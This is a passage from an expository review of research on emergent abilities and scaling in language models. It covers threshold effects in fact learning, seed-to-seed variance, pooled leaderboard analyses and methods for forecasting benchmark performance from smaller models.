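Du and colleagues observed a threshold in ordinary training data, where its cause is hard to find. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced one in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented hundreds of thousands of people and wrote short biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained Pythia-style models on the result. They then tested whether the models correctly completed sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

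With the mixture fixed, models below a certain size learned almost none of the facts, and models above it learned most of them. This threshold was smaller when biographies made up more of the training text. Increasing the share of biographies at a fixed model size had a similar effect. A 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was 0.4% when biographies made up 20% of the text, 0.8% at 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about 3 points or less. The accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on more biographies rose from nearly zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

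Extra training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model trained on each one about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of the facts.

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating the model's capacity as a budget. Web text contains an enormous range of things to learn, and each addition to capacity lowers the web loss by less than the one before. If that loss follows C + A/M^α, where M is the capacity spent on web text, one more unit lowers it by about αA/M^(α+1). The facts are all equally common, so one more unit spent on them always lowers the loss on biographies by the same amount, p, the frequency of each fact. Let r be the share of biographies in the training text. Learning them reduces the total loss more than learning further web text does when

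r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

Below the size at which this becomes true, the model does best by ignoring the biographies, even if it has room for all of them. Above that size, all additional capacity goes to the biographies until the model has learned them all.

Under the theory, removing some of the biographies while keeping their total share of the text the same can push the remaining facts over the threshold, because each one becomes more common. When Gu and colleagues tested this, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies but reached about 40% accuracy when trained on 56% of them. With 62.5% of them, each fact was still too rare and accuracy was nearly zero.

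Most of these results use exact match, which would explain the sudden gains if the metric argument is right. But Gu and colleagues found the same transitions in validation loss, the loss on held-out text, which improves with any increase in the probability of the right token. They also found the transitions on tasks that a model could not solve by memorising, such as picking the largest of 30 numbers. A 70-million-parameter model learned to do this with 60% accuracy from fewer than 3,500 different examples, although there are 10⁶⁰ possible lists.

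Real training data are much less uniform. Wikipedia mixes simple facts with difficult ones, and some are repeated across the web while others are rare. Gu and colleagues expect transitions to be harder to see in such data, because different facts cross their thresholds at different model sizes. Their theory predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of the model's size. In their synthetic data, doubling the model's size let it learn facts about 2.2 times as rare, while the theory predicted 2.4 times. They found a broadly similar pattern for real facts in three families of open models, using the number of visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how common a fact is.

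### Many small steps in a smooth curve

If different facts become learnable at different sizes, the average over all of them may look smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, build a theory of scaling laws on this idea. They make three assumptions. What a model learns consists of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which it has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful ones first. And the frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law, so that the kth most common skill is needed with probability

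p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

Suppose each piece of text needs one skill, and the loss on it is 1 nat before the model learns that skill and 0 afterwards. The average loss then equals the total frequency of the skills not yet learned. With α = 1, the most common skill has a frequency of 0.61, the second 0.15, the third 0.07, and so on.

| Skills learned | Average loss on all text | Loss on text that needs skill 30 |
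|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.008 | 0 |

Every doubling of the number of skills halves the average loss, which is a smooth power law. The last column has a single abrupt drop. When the model learns skill 30, the average falls by only 0.0007 nats, too little to notice on the curve. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, doubling the model's size doubles the number of skills, and the same power law holds for size. (Real exponents are much smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for Pythia models, so the average falls far more slowly than in this example.)

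The mechanism works in a small network trained on 500 versions of a puzzle. In each version, the network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Some versions were much more common than others in the training data. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped once the network was large enough or had enough data, while the loss averaged over all 500 followed a power law.

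Whether language models work this way is less certain. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Their theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills that each help a little, but they acknowledge that a gradual underlying process might explain it more simply. They also had only one training run for each model size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise.

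Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills directly, and the result roughly matched the theory. They grouped tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's weights would have to change to predict each one better, assuming that tokens in the same group depend on the same skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a later paper on related models, reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

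### Tasks that need several skills

In the quantization model, performance on a task that depends on one skill should rise abruptly. If a task uses several skills and benefits from each separately, its score should rise in stages, and the rise will look gradual when some of the skills are much rarer than others. But if a task is impossible without all of its skills, a language model can't do it until it learns the rarest one. In the example above, a model with 40 skills still can't do a task that needs skills 5, 12 and 70, because it lacks skill 70.

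*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) calculates how long the wait might be. Arora and Goyal start from the idea that understanding a short text takes several skills. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because", and know something about councils and protests. Arora and Goyal assume that each text needs a random combination of skills. They also assume that a model's mistakes on questions about texts account for its excess loss, which is the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum.

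They use random graph theory to show that most skills must have few errors once the total is small enough, however the errors are distributed over the skills. This avoids assuming that the errors are spread evenly, since nobody knows where a trained model's errors will fall. If a model with excess loss δ reaches some level of competence on single skills, the method guarantees the same level on combinations of k skills when the excess loss has fallen to δ/k.

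By the Chinchilla law, multiplying both the parameters and the training tokens by ten roughly halves the excess loss. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, should therefore handle pairs of skills as well as the original handled single skills. Handling groups of four equally well would take another tenfold increase in both parameters and tokens. Pairs would thus require 100 times the original compute, and groups of four 10,000 times.

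These guarantees are minimums, so a real model might combine skills sooner. Arora and Goyal are more impressed by how early combinations arrive than by how late. 10,000 skills form over 400 trillion possible groups of four, far too many for a training set to cover, so a model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills in groups that were absent from its training data.

The theory explains why models learn complex tasks later than simple ones, but it does not predict a jump. Competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Success rates can still rise steeply if a task requires every skill to work at once, by the same arithmetic that gives p^L for exact match. If a question needs five independent skills, raising the reliability of each from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the chance of success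 from 3% to 77%. If the answer is a single word, a more generous metric cannot give credit for getting part of it right.

### Which premises of the metric argument hold

The first premise of the metric argument is that the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow. This holds on average over ordinary text but not on some tasks. On MMLU and C-Eval, the average probability of the correct option stayed flat over a range in which the models' loss on text was steadily falling. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the loss itself changed sharply, which p^L cannot produce from smooth improvement per token.

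The fourth premise, that a different metric removes the jump, fails on the same tasks. A defender could reply that researchers have not yet tried the right metric. As Elhady and colleagues point out, a multiple-choice benchmark tests both knowledge of the subject and the ability to use the demonstrations to answer in the expected form. A model might learn law and history steadily but show none of it until it could connect an answer with the letter of an option. A test that asked for the same facts in another form might reveal the earlier progress. Models improved on RACE from the start in a similar format, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. The reply also makes the argument much harder to refute, because there is always another metric to try.

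The second premise, that exact match and multiple-choice grading distort the error rate, follows from arithmetic, so these experiments do not affect it. It may well explain the flat part of the GSM8K curve. The third premise, that small tests cannot distinguish a low score from zero, also holds, but it does not explain the MMLU results. The standard error of a score near 25% is only about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and about 1.2 points on C-Eval, which has 1,346.

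The gains that remain under continuous metrics often start late and then build gradually. On the four benchmarks where Du and colleagues found a late start, scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Gu and colleagues' theory also predicts an abrupt change in slope, after which loss on the biographies falls steadily as capacity grows. That fall looks like a jump only when the facts take up little capacity compared with everything else the model has learned. Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable. A delayed but gradual rise need not be sharp, but as Wei argued, extending the flat part of the curve would not predict it.

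## Chance differences between training runs

Most scaling curves in the dispute over emergence plot one model at each size. Retraining a model with another seed would give different weights and a different score, but repeating a large run usually costs too much. For this reason, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs; one set of its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used about a trillion tokens. In the one setup that the researchers repeated, their method's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds.

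Differences of a point or so would not produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found much larger ones. Near the size at which an ability seems to appear, runs that differed only in their seed split into a group that had the ability and a group that lacked it. A distribution with two peaks like this is called bimodal. (Rosie Zhao led this work, which first appeared in 2025. A different Zhao led the study that called chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage.)

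### How a gradual change can look like a jump

In a hypothetical example, a run scores 90% if it learns a task and 5% if it doesn't, and the chance of learning it rises steadily over four model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

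The average rises by 17 points at every step, while the typical run goes from failure to success between the second and third sizes. This switch happens only because the chance of success passes 50% there.

A researcher who trains one model per size gets one random draw from each row. The probability of two failures followed by two successes is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 23%. If we also count jumps that come one size earlier or later, 54% of such researchers would see a single clean jump. Another 39% would see the score fall at some point as the model grew.

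A handful of runs per model size would give only a rough estimate of how often training succeeds. If the true chance of success is 50%, the share of successes has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten runs and 3.5 points with 200.

### Hundreds of small models

Zhao and colleagues could do that many runs because they used small Transformers and simple tasks. For addition, they trained 200 models of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. The models wrote each answer backwards, which let them compute each carry before using it, and the sums included markers to help match up the digits. They varied the network's width, from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer, and its depth, from 1 to 12 layers. They tested each model on 64,000 sums, enough to distinguish low accuracy from zero, which a small test can fail to do.

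None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average over all runs rose more gradually. The share of runs that got at least 20% of the sums right also rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs, except for a sharper change between two and three layers.

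The high group did not slowly separate from the low one. It appeared abruptly once the network had two heads per layer or three layers, and Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity that the task requires. They checked it by measuring how far the distribution of scores at each size was from the distribution at the largest size. The distance dropped sharply at the minimum capacity and then shrank slowly, even across the size where the most common score leapt. (The exact depth is uncertain, because an appendix lists two-layer models among those with the clearest split.)

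In a second task, models had to count up from one number to another. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test extended these to 60. All the one-layer models failed the test, whatever their width, though they were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

Zhao and colleagues picked out the most abrupt and the smoothest of the 250 counting curves. The models behind both curves had the same data and settings. Because these curves are extremes, they show that chance can produce either shape, but not how often. The models on each curve shared a seed number, but this does not meaningfully connect them, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different model sizes.

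Counting also produced a U-shaped curve, with the average score of four-layer models first falling and then rising as the models became wider. The successful runs improved steadily with width, but the share of runs that succeeded fell and then recovered, so the chance of success does not always increase with size. A similar change in the share of successful runs could explain why scores fall over several model sizes before rising on the tasks that Wei raised against the metric argument.

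### Relearning MMLU

To study larger models without pre-training each one from scratch, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions. For each mixture, they trained 80 copies of the 500-million-parameter model, each with different random numbers in those layers at the start.

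When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better.

Guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 0% is not naming an option. The high group includes models that had learned to answer with a valid letter but scored no better than chance. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model had learned the answer format. Zhao and colleagues had expected this because earlier work linked the jump on MMLU to learning the format, and they acknowledge that their training was too limited to restore the original model's knowledge.

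Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version split in the same way, but with fewer MMLU questions in the mixture. At 10%, they all scored around chance or better. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to size. But the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one twice, so the extra training may explain some of the difference. An appendix also lists 20 copies per mixture for the larger model instead of 80.

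### Whether the metric creates the two groups

Zhao and colleagues first scored addition by exact match, which could itself have separated the runs into groups. They therefore rescored it with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over all the sums. They chose the highest loss because errors are rare in such long answers and an average over all the tokens would hide them. The runs still formed two groups. A defender of the metric argument could object that using the highest loss keeps some of the harshness of exact match, since one bad token is enough to spoil the score.

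The MMLU result is less open to that objection because it uses ordinary loss. Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the 10% mixture, the p-value was below 0.001, which means that if the true distribution had only one peak, a distance that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The test doesn't show that there are exactly two groups or that they are far apart.

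Some groups even showed up in the loss but not in accuracy, because models that all scored near zero could assign different probabilities to the right answers. By contrast, the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, with no obvious sign that some copies had learned the MMLU format and others had not.

### Failing by learning a different rule

A third experiment shows that a model can score low and still have learned something. Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers on artificial English sentences and had them turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" instead. All the question examples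 in training fitted both rules, while the test sentences fitted only the correct one.

With three layers, the scores of the 80 runs formed a single cluster around 70%, because most runs followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. By chance, a six-layer model could therefore score much lower than a typical three-layer model.

The training text also included statements for the model to copy, some of which favoured the correct rule. When the share of those statements reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to 80%. So the average over many runs can also change sharply, at least when the training data change.

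### What is real and what is apparent

In this account, a jump between two models on a scaling curve reflects a real difference in ability, since one model can do the task and the other cannot. But the model size at which the jump occurs may have no special importance, because it could be different in another set of training runs.

Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues, finding that continuous metrics do not always smooth out a breakthrough. They also disagree with the view that a particular size unlocks each ability, because they find that a task's minimum capacity can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. A single small model's failure is then weak evidence that models of its size cannot do the task. In a plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they warn against using a single model to judge what models of a given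 size can do.

It is unclear whether chance differences between training runs explain the jumps reported in 2022, because nobody has trained GPT-3 hundreds of times. Every GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla model with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than random guessing on MMLU. If luck had mattered a great deal across that range, a model in at least one of these families would probably have done better. A training run's probability of success could still have risen gradually between 10 and 70 billion parameters, where there were few models to compare.

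### Evidence from full pre-training

The main weakness of these experiments is that none repeats the full pre-training of a large language model. The addition and counting tasks test models on longer sequences than they trained on, and other research has found that runs vary more on unfamiliar inputs. The Qwen models kept most of their original weights and only had to recover an ability the original model had.

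Fully pre-trained models seem more consistent. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Scores on standard benchmarks were similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden loss spikes during training.

But these benchmarks were not well suited to finding a split between runs. Every model scored at chance on four of the eight, so those four could not reveal one. Runs with similar scores can also have different abilities. On the individual questions of two science benchmarks, agreement between runs with different seeds was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These limitations help reconcile the result with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that some small models never learned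 to copy a string, although others of the same size did.

There is less evidence from larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, varied greatly across eight seeds. The scores varied even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights differed. However, eight runs are too few to tell reliably whether the scores form two groups or are just widely spread.

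*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds. Two runs scored about 76, while the third scored 68.7 and did worse on both logic and instruction-following. The paper interprets the low score as an occasional failure, not ordinary variation. This resembles the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe, but the evidence is a single bad run, and fine-tuning may not vary in the same way as pre-training.

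### Thousands of leaderboard models

Another way to avoid relying on a few runs is to use models that other people have already trained, as Sun and Wang (2025) did in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis*. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and 4,569 models on six harder ones.

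Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of the 12 benchmarks. Scores changed gradually but unevenly with model size, and some curves were wavy or U-shaped. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond those sizes, gains became unpredictable, and scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks. They call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities". An earlier study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), also found a gradual curve across 577 models, but it used a combined measure of general ability, which would average out jumps on single tasks.

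Pooling models that differ in more than size can make a sudden jump look gradual. For example, if three hypothetical model families each go from 25% to 70% in a single step, but at different sizes, the pooled results can show a gradual rise.

| Parameters | Family A | Family B | Family C | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 billion | 70% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
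| 20 billion | 70% | 70% | 25% | 55% |
| 70 billion | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The pooled average rises by 15 points at each step, although no family improves gradually. Real families probably differ in this way, because they train on different amounts and kinds of text. If abilities depend on pre-training loss, as Du and colleagues propose, models of the same size can be on opposite sides of a threshold.

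*Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier preprint on the same 1,186 models, gives details of the method. Its main analysis allowed for differences between architectures only by moving each architecture's whole curve up or down. That would not line up the jumps in the table, because the families differ in where they jump. The method also fits smooth curves by design, which tends to round off sharp corners.

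The sample is less varied than its size suggests. About 54% of the models used the Llama architecture, and 63% were fine-tuned versions of other models. A fifth had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, so many were probably variants of a few base models rather than separate pre-training runs. Only about 2% had more than 35 billion parameters, so the curves are least reliable at the sizes where many of the 2022 jumps occurred.

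Some of the preprint's results suggest that pooling hid real effects. Among models that were only pre-trained, size had little visible effect on MMLU scores, though it made a large difference within the Gopher and Chinchilla families. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the curves have no flat stretch at the start, but report that MMLU scores began to rise only at about 1.3 billion parameters.

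The leaderboard results are still good evidence against a single size at which an ability appears in every model, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens within one model family. A developer can use an average over seeds to estimate how the next run of the same model will score, because those runs differ only by chance. An average over a leaderboard also depends on which models people happened to build and submit. Neither average can show whether models fall into two groups, which would be visible only in the spread of scores among similar models of the same size.

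## Whether new abilities can be predicted

A score can jump sharply and still be predictable. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, exact match requires all of them to be right, and each step up in model size cuts the chance of a wrong token by three quarters, from 40% to 10% to 2.5%. The score then rises from almost zero to 12% to 60%. A researcher who had measured the token errors of the first two models could have forecast the third model's score.

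A smooth curve can be much harder to extrapolate. In the table below, scores for two hypothetical abilities follow S-shaped curves as models grow, with one leveling off at 100% and the other at 30%.

| Model, by size | Ability A | Ability B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Second | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Third | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Sixth | 50% | 23% |
| Ninth | 95% | 30% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 4.5% is about 0.7 points, so forecasters could not tell from the first three models' results which curve an ability was on. They therefore look for another measurement that changes early and in a regular way.

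### Counting rare successes

A model that fails a problem on its first attempt may still solve it once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues' *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) measures such rates with a method called PassUntil. The method samples answers until r of them are correct, with r usually 1 or 2, and stops after about 100,000 attempts if it hasn't reached r. Pass@k instead fixes the number of samples in advance. If PassUntil needs K samples to get r correct answers, the estimated pass rate is r/K.

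As in the metric argument, they assume that the loss on the right answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, which gives

pass rate = exp(−c / N^α)

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − α log N

For example, suppose the pass rate is 0.01% at 100 million parameters and 1% at 1 billion. Its negative natural logarithm has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in size, the pass rate will be 10% at 10 billion parameters and 32% at 100 billion. The smallest model would almost certainly score zero on a 200-question test with one attempt per question.

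Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller models to forecast the pass rate of the largest. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that OpenAI released with Codex, and on two tasks from BIG-Bench. They made one forecast by fitting a line to the average over all questions and another by fitting each question separately. For questions that the small models never solved, the second method used the loss on the reference answer.

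| Task | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Understanding dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emoji, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first row is the paper's main result, a forecast within 0.05% of the true value. The forecast in the last row is off by 19%, and fitting each question separately made it less accurate. The extrapolation was also short, since the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for fitting, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Guessing films from emoji is on the 2022 list of emergent tasks, but a model that succeeds 0.26% of the time has not yet reached the jump in performance, so Hu and colleagues had forecast a point on the part of the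 curve that normally looks flat.

The estimate r/K also tends to be too high when r is small, because one lucky early success ends the sampling. With r = 1 and a true pass rate of 1%, the estimate averages 4.7%. The forecasts and the measured values share this bias, so the comparison in the table is still fair, but the absolute rates may be too high. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses would far outnumber the rare real successes.

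OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation of the same kind. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and registered the forecasts before training finished. It used the relationship

−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

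Two models with the same average logarithm can have very different ordinary scores. A model that solves every problem 10% of the time scores 10%, while one that solves half the problems every time and the other half 1% of the time scores about 50%, yet their average logarithms are equal. The formula also applies only to problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once, given enough samples. That excludes problems that are entirely beyond the small models, and a larger model becoming able to solve those would be the most worrying kind of emergence.

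Some abilities also improve faster than the straight line predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the demonstrations follow unusual patterns, and on five of them the line bent towards higher pass rates as models grew. They call this accelerated emergence and suggest that a network may contain several circuits that can solve the task. A circuit that does worse in small models but improves faster will eventually take over, and the small models' results will contain almost no sign of it. The acceleration cannot be explained by a task having several steps, because if each step follows the formula, the easy steps stop contributing to the improvement first and the hardest step then slows it down.

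A curve based on two such circuits fitted the results well. But Hu and colleagues fitted it after the tests, which had only 20 questions per task, and they accept that they have not predicted any of these curves. A forecaster who assumed a straight line would have underestimated the larger models' performance.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

Another approach makes the forecast in two steps. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues first predict the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, then convert that loss into accuracy:

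loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

The first equation has the same form as the scaling law for ordinary text. The second is an S-shaped curve centered at L₀. The letters other than N and D are constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

The researchers trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the accuracy of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the small models used about 1% as much compute as training the two targets. On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. Predicting accuracy directly from parameter and token counts, without first predicting the loss,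 gave average errors of more than 30 points.

The forecasts for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, were about 17% too low in relative terms. The loss on ordinary web text predicted this benchmark much better than the loss on the benchmark's own answers, while the opposite was true for MMLU. A forecaster therefore has to choose the right intermediate measure for each task. A small model can help with this choice, because the benchmarks on which its loss fluctuated most between its last few snapshots also tended to have the largest forecast errors.

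The MMLU forecast was for an unusual version of the test, in which Bhagia and colleagues scored the model by which full written answer it gave the highest probability. In the usual version, the prompt lists all the options and the model answers with a letter. They note that scores on the full-answer version improve over a wide range of model sizes, while models cannot do the letter version until they have several billion parameters. This supports the idea that small models learn some of the knowledge that MMLU tests before they can answer in the required format. It also means that the accurate forecast did not cover the jump in scores on the letter version.

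Meta used a similar method for its flagship Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports fitting the first step to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP and extrapolating to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly 4,000 times as much. The paper shows a forecast for just one benchmark, ARC Challenge, and it was only slightly too low. But for the second step Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small models. The Llama 2 results already showed how accuracy rises as the loss falls, so only the loss forecast had to extrapolate across the full gap in compute.

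### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

The loss on a correct answer usually falls steadily, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced where the regularity disappears in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). (Rylan Schaeffer also led the 2023 paper that made the metric argument.) The score comes from a series of calculations:

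1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could have written.
2. The scoring software divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, so that their shares add up to 1.
3. It turns the shares into a Brier score or an accuracy grade.

Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 and the only serious alternative 0.0005. In a larger model, these rise to 0.01 and 0.02. The correct option is now ten times as probable, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67% to 33%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Knowing the correct option's share isn't always enough to tell whether the model will answer correctly. With four options, a model that gives the correct one a 40% share gets the question right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 60%.

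Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the result and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the probability from the first step, but for only about 40% after the second step. Converting the shares to Brier scores made little further difference, and converting them to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

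The Brier score therefore cannot make results easier to forecast, because the second step has already made them depend on the wrong options. It can still make a jump disappear, as in the 2023 rescoring of LaMDA. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option.

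They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. In their data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, but for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler method, using an intermediate loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It improved their forecasts on some benchmarks but made them much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. Their ordinary method still forecast the average MMLU score well, so a test's overall score can sometimes be predicted even when individual questions behave irregularly.

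### Forecasting one ability from others

Most developers publish too few models in each family to fit a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from 77 existing models from 21 families. They ordered the models by ability rather than compute, because some families perform better than others with the same compute.

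They began with scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and looked for a few underlying numbers from which all the scores could be approximately reconstructed. Three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is roughly a model's general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third is mostly programming. Calling these numbers S, they propose

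S ≈ θ × log C + ν

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) ≈ β × S + γ

The constants θ and ν differ between families and represent how efficiently each family turns compute into ability. The constants β and γ depend on the task and are the same for every family. The second equation makes accuracy an S-shaped function of ability. If a model scores 5%, raising the left side by 1 three times takes its accuracy to 13%, then 28%, then 51%.

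Ruan and colleagues applied this to four BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curve to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. The curves were smooth, and the forecasts were often accurate even when the weaker models were only slightly better than guessing. Forecasts from compute alone were much less accurate. In May 2024 they also published forecasts for models that did not yet exist, and by September they had found them accurate for 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

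Their approach also worked for prompting methods. Using models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they predicted how well stronger models would do on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, and with a vote over five chains. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew more steeply with ability than the further gain from voting. The 2022 list includes both methods as emergent, so this is evidence that the benefit of an "emergent" method can be predicted.

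In the best-known result, Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to weaker models and used it to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Because GPT-4's compute was secret, they also needed its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Predicting one ability of a finished model from its other abilities can save testing, but it gives no warning before the model exists. They tested their predictions on only three held-out scores, two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2.

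Forecasts for more recent models have wider margins of error when they use a single benchmark. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and GPQA Diamond, which tests science knowledge. The two scores correlated at 0.72, but predicting the science score from the coding score had a 95% margin of about 16 points either way. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, under varying conditions, which probably adds to the spread.

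### Predicting where a flat curve will turn upwards

The methods so far need some sign of the ability in the weaker models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues took on the harder case, in which every available model still scores at chance, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Like Du and colleagues, they plot performance against pre-training loss L, and describe it with an elbow function:

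performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

While the loss is above the elbow, E, the score stays at B, the level expected from guessing. Once the loss falls below E, the score rises linearly with slope A. The function is crude, but it is used only to find E.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task moves the elbow to a higher loss, so weaker models start to succeed. The more examples they use, the further it moves. Snell and colleagues found that the position of the elbow follows

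E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

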